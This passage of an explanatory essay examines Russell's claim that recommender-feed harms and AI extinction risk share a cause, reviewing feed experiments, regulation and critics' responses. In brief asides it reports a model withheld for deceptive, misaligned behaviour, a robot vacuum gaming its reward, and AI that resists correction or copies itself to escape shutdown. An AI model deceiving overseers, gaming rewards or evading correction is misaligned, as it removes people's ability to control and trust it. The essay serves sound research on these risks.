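- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
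- *Add News* inserted stories on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible news sources of varied politics.

The average effects across all five were small. An index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, equivalent to moving someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. The figure is therefore hard to compare with the 2.11 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' trial, which measured only warmth towards the other party.

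The team had registered ten outcomes in advance, and seven showed no significant change, including well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence. With that many tests, one result just past the usual threshold deserves some caution. But all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, and *Add News* and the version that lowered toxic posts each did so significantly.

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The rise on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best even for keeping people there, so a better feed needn't always cost the company money. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*.

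Stray and colleagues expect such an algorithm to have a larger effect than this if a platform adopted it, because it would also reach phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to write differently. This is plausible given the limits of short trials on individuals, but their experiment couldn't measure it.

In the experiment, researchers decided that less hostility would be good and changed the ranking to reduce it, which resembles the row in the table where designers choose the right version of Bob. None of the five algorithms started out uncertain about what its users wanted and then tried to learn it, as an algorithm in an assistance game would. The researchers may well have chosen correctly, but users of *Add News* became less polarised and liked the result less, so the choice was not simply what users wanted.

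WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a project somewhat closer to Russell's idea. Meta employees and outside researchers, some from Berkeley, changed Facebook's ranking for volunteers so the feed would respond to their feedback over several months.

### Checks after release and proof before it

Most policy proposals for feeds aim to let outsiders see what platforms are doing and to give users a choice. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, makes several of these proposals law for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks that their recommenders pose to society, reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user and give approved researchers data for studying the risks.

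This would address part of Russell's complaint to the Senate about secrecy. But it doesn't specify what a platform should maximise, and access to data alone wouldn't allow a direct test of step 2. Letting users choose their feed may also do little for people who never change their settings, or whose accounts already reflect years of algorithmic suggestions.

For highly capable AI, Russell wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its progress. Russell told NDTV that merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track", as there is for aircraft and medicines, and thought Amodei was really asking for one too.

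Russell also compared AI with nuclear power at a summit in New Delhi (Mint, 2026). He said that European nuclear plants must keep the risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, whereas some AI engineers put the risk of their work causing catastrophe at 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That can't be right, because even a certain catastrophe is only 10 million times as likely as a one-in-10-million event. The engineers' figures are also personal guesses and don't refer to a single year. The comparison still supports his point that other dangerous technologies face far stricter limits, but it doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

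Today's leading AI systems may never be able to meet Russell's demand. Mint quotes him as calling the training of language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" and saying that superficial fixes can't make it safe. If he is right, the rule would force companies to build a different kind of AI.

In October 2026, Russell discussed whether alignment is possible. OpenAI had just scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what we want and then leaving it to run,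 but he considers such a machine unattainable. He again called for compulsory government certification.

Russell has said for years that nobody can write down everything that matters, and the assistance game starts from that premise. He rules out perfect knowledge of human wishes, but a machine that stays uncertain and open to correction doesn't need it. He would still have to show that such a machine can be built and that it remains correctable once it is confident.

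Governments have so far tended to act after release. Gilman writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after launch because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun talking to the major AI companies about an approval system like the one for medicines.

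A suspension works only if the company still controls the model. In the interview with ERR, Russell warned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies, so he wants permanent safety locks in the chips that run them. He also calls for a cryptographic shutdown code that an AI agent couldn't break or delete while copying itself. A feed that runs on the company's own computers doesn't need either measure, because the company can suspend it directly.

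### Which parts carry over

It makes sense for both a feed and a more capable machine to treat behaviour as evidence of what people want, ask them when it is ambiguous, and keep objectives open to revision. Both systems also raise the same unsolved question of which changes in a person are acceptable, which is good evidence that the two problems have something in common. This supports Vendrov and Nixon's case for practising on feeds, where mistakes are usually reversible.

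Audits and data access carry over less well from recommenders to extinction risk. Like lawsuits, they find harm after it has started, which is tolerable if somebody can then change the ranking. They are still useful for AI systems that do limited damage and stay under control. But they are no defence against a machine that can prevent its own correction, because it is too late if an auditor discovers this after release.

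Requiring proof of safety before release could apply to feeds as well, and the comparison with medicines fits them better than it fits the machines Russell has in mind. Before releasing a new ranking algorithm to everyone, a platform could test it as a drug company tests a medicine, by giving it to some users but not others and comparing the harms. Stray's team has shown that such a trial can run for six months and detect quite small effects. Nobody can run such a trial to find out whether a machine would escape human control, because one bad result could be the catastrophe itself. The developer would need a convincing argument, based on how the machine works, that it would stay under control, and the assistance game is so far only a sketch of how to make one.

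## Did the argument persuade AI ethics critics?

Russell's argument gives AI ethics critics a reason to take extinction risk seriously without giving up the concerns they already have. A critic counts as persuaded if they credited the argument with changing their mind, adopted its claim that the two problems share a cause, or joined work on both problems because of it. Agreeing that recommenders do harm isn't enough, since many critics already thought so. Lanier was worried about manipulation by recommenders in 2014, and Chiang criticized Facebook's goals in 2017, both before *Human Compatible* came out. Supporting the same laws as Russell isn't enough either, because people can support a law for different reasons.

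### Reviewers who had just read the book

Russell makes the argument in one of its bluntest forms in *Human Compatible*, which Leslie (2019) reviewed for *Nature* in *Raging robots, hapless humans*. Leslie called the book a major stride in AI studies, particularly for its emphasis on ethics, and admired its discussion of how people misuse AI. But Russell did not convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Leslie thought that Russell's definition reduced intelligence to skill at achieving goals, and that Russell himself half admitted this was too narrow. He saw little intelligence in examples such as a machine that suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. He thought the real control problem was how to rein in the people building AI on the basis of that definition.

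Leslie therefore accepted that AI already does harm but rejected the machine in step 4. The pages he praised were about misuse, which Russell treats as a separate problem from machines with the wrong objective, so his praise does not support the claim that recommender harms and extinction risk share one cause.

In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) reviewed Russell's book for *Physics Today*. She led a University of Cambridge project on the stories people tell about AI. Dihal found Russell's treatment of current ethical issues "commendable", but she mainly complained that too many people write about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and too few about more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice. She wanted Russell to say whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already threatens the climate,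 safety and privacy. She agreed that a few brilliant people should work on superintelligence, but stressed "a few".

Dihal treats present harms and superintelligence as competing for attention. Russell's claim that recommender harms and extinction risk share a cause is meant to remove that choice, since work on social media feeds would help reduce both. Dihal's review doesn't discuss this claim or mention social media.

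The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to Russell at greater length. She is only loosely an AI ethics critic, because her main objection concerns the nature of intelligence. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, answered that nobody could simply "insert" an objective into a machine with general intelligence. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expected a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals as people do, by living in human society, and she expected its common sense and values to restrain how it pursued them.

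Mitchell also doubted that such a machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. She borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who pointed out that people can't use the calculating power of their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. A computer that could really think might be no better at sums than people are. She admitted that she couldn't prove any of this.

Recommenders seem to be a counterexample to Mitchell's view, since engineers do insert objectives into them and the systems pursue those objectives without common sense. But Mitchell could accept this and reply that it is true only because recommenders are narrow. On her view, the fault in step 1 should fade as machines become generally intelligent, whereas Russell expects it to become more dangerous. Evidence about feeds would not settle which of them is right.

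Mitchell thought in 2019 that general AI would take many decades, if not centuries. At the Senate hearing where Russell testified, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers had once thought much the same about human-level AI, but now believed it could be a few years or decades away (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). If they are right, the disagreement between Mitchell and Russell is more urgent than it looked in 2019, but no closer to being resolved.

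Mitchell came closer to Russell in her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She began with ordinary machines that had followed the wrong objective. One programmer wanted a robot vacuum to stop hitting the furniture, so he rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper touched something, and it learned to drive backwards. Mitchell accepted that such misunderstandings are common, which comes close to accepting the general claim behind step 1. But she did not accept that they point to a danger for humanity, and she again argued that nobody could separate a machine's intelligence from its goals.

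She also doubted Russell's remedy. Researchers have taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of its attempts looked best. Mitchell thought kindness or truthfulness would be far harder to teach, since people sometimes want an assistant to be less than frank to protect someone's privacy or safety. She doesn't mention recommenders in the column, so she doesn't address Russell's main large-scale example of the fault.

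### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Four of that paper's authors objected: Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not to be confused with the researcher Melanie Mitchell).

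In their statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, they wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" (DAIR, 2023). They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and said they had made the same proposals in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

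They also objected to the institute's longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and linked it to a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that not everyone has the privilege of ignoring active harms. Three days after the statement, Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) endorsed its account of present harms and called for government regulation based on people's rights.

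The four were responding to the pause letter, not to Russell's argument about social media. Still, their explanation of harm conflicts with his claim that recommender harms and extinction risk share one cause, because they blame people and corporations where he blames misspecified objectives. Russell could reply that a company's objective may be misspecified too, but nothing in the statement suggests that they would describe the problem that way. Both sides wanted watermarks, but agreeing on a policy is little evidence that his argument persuaded them.

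The one-sentence statement on extinction that Russell signed came two months later. This time the critics' reply came from Bender and Alex Hanna, in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real dangers. The article also covers discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, wage theft by management software, and the spread of hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English. The last of these overlaps with Russell's worries about feeds, but Bender and Hanna call the potential to wipe out humanity "imagined".

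Bender and Hanna had not softened their criticism by May 2026. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), they criticized in detail a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on "The Existential Threat of AI". The episode's description calls the panel part of his "descent into doomerism".

None of these critics says that Russell's argument changed their mind, and none adopts his claim that recommender harms and extinction risk share one cause. This is fairly good evidence that the argument didn't persuade the reviewers, who had read the book, but weaker evidence about AI ethics critics in general. People rarely say that an argument has persuaded them, and some critics may have had no occasion to. Rejecting the argument doesn't necessarily indicate hostility towards AI safety, since Shah and Freitas-Groff also had doubts about the social media example.

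### The summary that set the uprising aside

Russell's argument can reach an AI ethics audience in pieces. For example, Wright (2022), then partnerships manager at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarised Russell's World Economic Forum podcast for the institute's readers in *Rise of the machines*. The institute is a non-profit that teaches the public about AI ethics.

The summary passes on step 2 with little change. But Wright presents it as fact, without Russell's caveat that it rested on mathematical models.

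Wright's version of step 3 differs more from Russell's. In it, users start to specialise in particular streams of content, which creates polarisation between people interested in different subjects, whereas Russell had political extremism in mind. Wright also gives more weight to money, explaining that researchers who know about the effect may lack the power to change a profitable algorithm.

Wright's summary leaves out step 4. According to Wright, Russell says that a rise of general AI against humans is "not on the cards" and that other issues come first. Russell dismisses films in which machines wake up and turn on people, so Wright may have mistaken his rejection of that plot for a rejection of the danger. The summary also leaves out Russell's ocean example and his remark that better AI means worse outcomes.

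Oddly, Russell's remedy remains, including the idea that an uncertain machine will ask permission. Readers therefore learn how Russell would keep a powerful machine under control but not why he thinks people might lose control of it.

The article shows that someone can repeat most of what Russell says about social media and still believe that he isn't worried about machines turning against people. It includes his example but leaves out the conclusion the example was meant to support. However, summarising an interview isn't the same as endorsing it, and one article can't represent a whole institute, let alone a field.

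### Other reasons to work together

People can work on both problems without accepting that they have the same cause. In 2023 a group of former White House advisers and technology researchers, including Gebru, signed a statement against AI harms. Alondra Nelson, who had served in the Biden administration, shared it online. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that she added the view of a working group she belonged to, which thought that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention. That is very close to Russell's position, but the reason she quoted was only that both matter.

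Solving today's problems might also reduce later dangers. In their Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from surveillance, disinformation, manipulation and military misuse. They say that refocusing on these concerns could unite people with different goals and help counter longer-term existential risks. They recommend much of the work on feeds that Russell's argument supports, but they start from the opposite view of superintelligence.

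*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes a third approach, examining how existing AI could affect threats to humanity's survival that researchers had already identified. Its account of how present AI could contribute to extinction resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative theory, in which ordinary harms leave societies less able to cope with a shock. A critic convinced by this account could start working on extinction risk without holding any view on misspecified objectives.

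The senators who heard Russell testify in July 2023 drew their own connection between social media and AI. In his opening remarks, before any witness spoke, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress must not repeat its mistake with social media, "which was to delay and disregard the dangers". Senator Josh Hawley said that the same companies were involved in both. Hendrix's transcript shows that Blumenthal had already read the witnesses' written testimony, so Russell may have influenced him. But both senators drew a lesson about slow legislators and powerful companies, and they could have reached it without Russell.

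The third sign of persuasion is therefore hard to recognise. Stray and his colleagues at CHAI brought advocacy groups and the BBC into their work on recommenders, so different communities did cooperate. But the work was on feeds, and contributors could have joined because they cared about news or well-being. To count them as persuaded, someone would have to show that they took up both problems because of Russell's argument.

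### How far apart are the two communities?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classed a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each person's papers, and studied the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

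Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the total but lowers both communities' figures. For every 100 such links, the percentages imply about 277 links between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors. That makes 491 of 591 links within a community, or 83.1 per cent, so the overall figure can't include any links to mixed authors.

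Mixed authors were the largest group, at 51 per cent of the network, compared with 27 per cent for pure safety and 22 per cent for pure ethics. The headline figure excludes them, so it describes collaboration among only about half of the authors in the network. However, the mixed label is broad, since a safety researcher who once used a keyword from the ethics list would qualify. The division between pure safety and pure ethics authors is also real, because only about half of their links would have stayed within a community if they had chosen partners at random.

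Roytburg and Miller also argue that the safety and ethics communities are connected mainly through a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between the communities. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. Co-author chains of up to five steps provide better evidence of a gap, since they connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

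Their description of the two fields helps explain why AI ethics researchers would be hard to persuade. They write that AI safety researchers often attribute failure to "a mis-specified objective function", while AI ethics researchers attribute it to social and technical systems that reproduce historical inequities. If so, accepting Russell's claim of a shared cause would require ethics researchers to redescribe their own subject in the terms that safety researchers already use.

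The study gives little evidence about whether the argument changed anything. Its data begin in 2020, the year after *Human Compatible* appeared, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Co-authorship records also don't show what people believe. Roytburg and Miller drew some of their ethics keywords from literature on regulation that includes a paper Russell co-wrote, so his work could be classified on either side of the divide. They also treat broad support for the 2023 pause as a sign of common ground, although the *Stochastic Parrots* authors had attacked the letter that proposed it.

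In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) present the field as less divided. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, found by November 2023, and sorted them by the risks they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, a category that includes the few papers directly about existential risk. This is partly because one of their search terms, "robust", brought in a lot of routine engineering. The search also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place.

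Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two sides could find common ground in ordinary safety engineering, as used for aircraft and medicines. They want research on existential risk to continue, but warn that making it the defining concern may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk. They call for more work on "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social and political questions into the technical work, and cite Lazar and Nelson's *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short piece in *Science*.

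The warning about resistance suggests that Russell's argument could backfire. A critic who would have supported better rules for feeds might become suspicious if told that the rules are also practice for preventing extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not test this, and their review can't show whether it has happened.

Russell now leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the AI safety and ethics communities together. Roytburg and Miller praise it as an "inaugural act of unification", but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. A list of its participants would show who is willing to share a conference with the other side, but not why they came. A fairness researcher might attend to present a paper, meet regulators or argue with Russell.

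### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Many critics fear that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. If the warnings do draw attention away from present harms, critics have a practical reason to resist Russell's argument even if they find it plausible.

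Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have this effect in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were American, apart from 1,500 British people in the second study. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's risks.

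As one would expect, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
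| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings were a distraction, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The drop did not recur in the third study. The only change that clearly remained significant after the correction was the rise of 0.18 in the first study, the opposite of what a distraction would produce. People in the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

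This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make members of the public care less about bias or job losses. It doesn't answer the critics' larger worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government could move money from work on discrimination to work on extinction risk even if voters remained just as worried about both.

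*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises and finds several of them doubtful. One is that talk of extinction caused the surge of hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made people worry about extinction. The paper concedes that warnings could distract if they are very abstract, concern only systems that don't yet exist, and explicitly play down current harms. Russell's argument starts with social media and does none of these things, so it may be less of a distraction than most warnings about extinction, even if it hasn't won over the critics who complain of distraction.

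Hoes and Gilardi put existential and immediate risks in separate sets of headlines, so their experiments could not measure how people respond to reading that the two share a cause. Researchers could adapt their method to test this with people who work on AI ethics. One group would read an account of harm from feeds, a second would read a warning about extinction, and a third would read both. A fourth would read both along with Russell's claim that the same fault lies behind them. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show whether the claim makes critics more or less willing to work on both problems.
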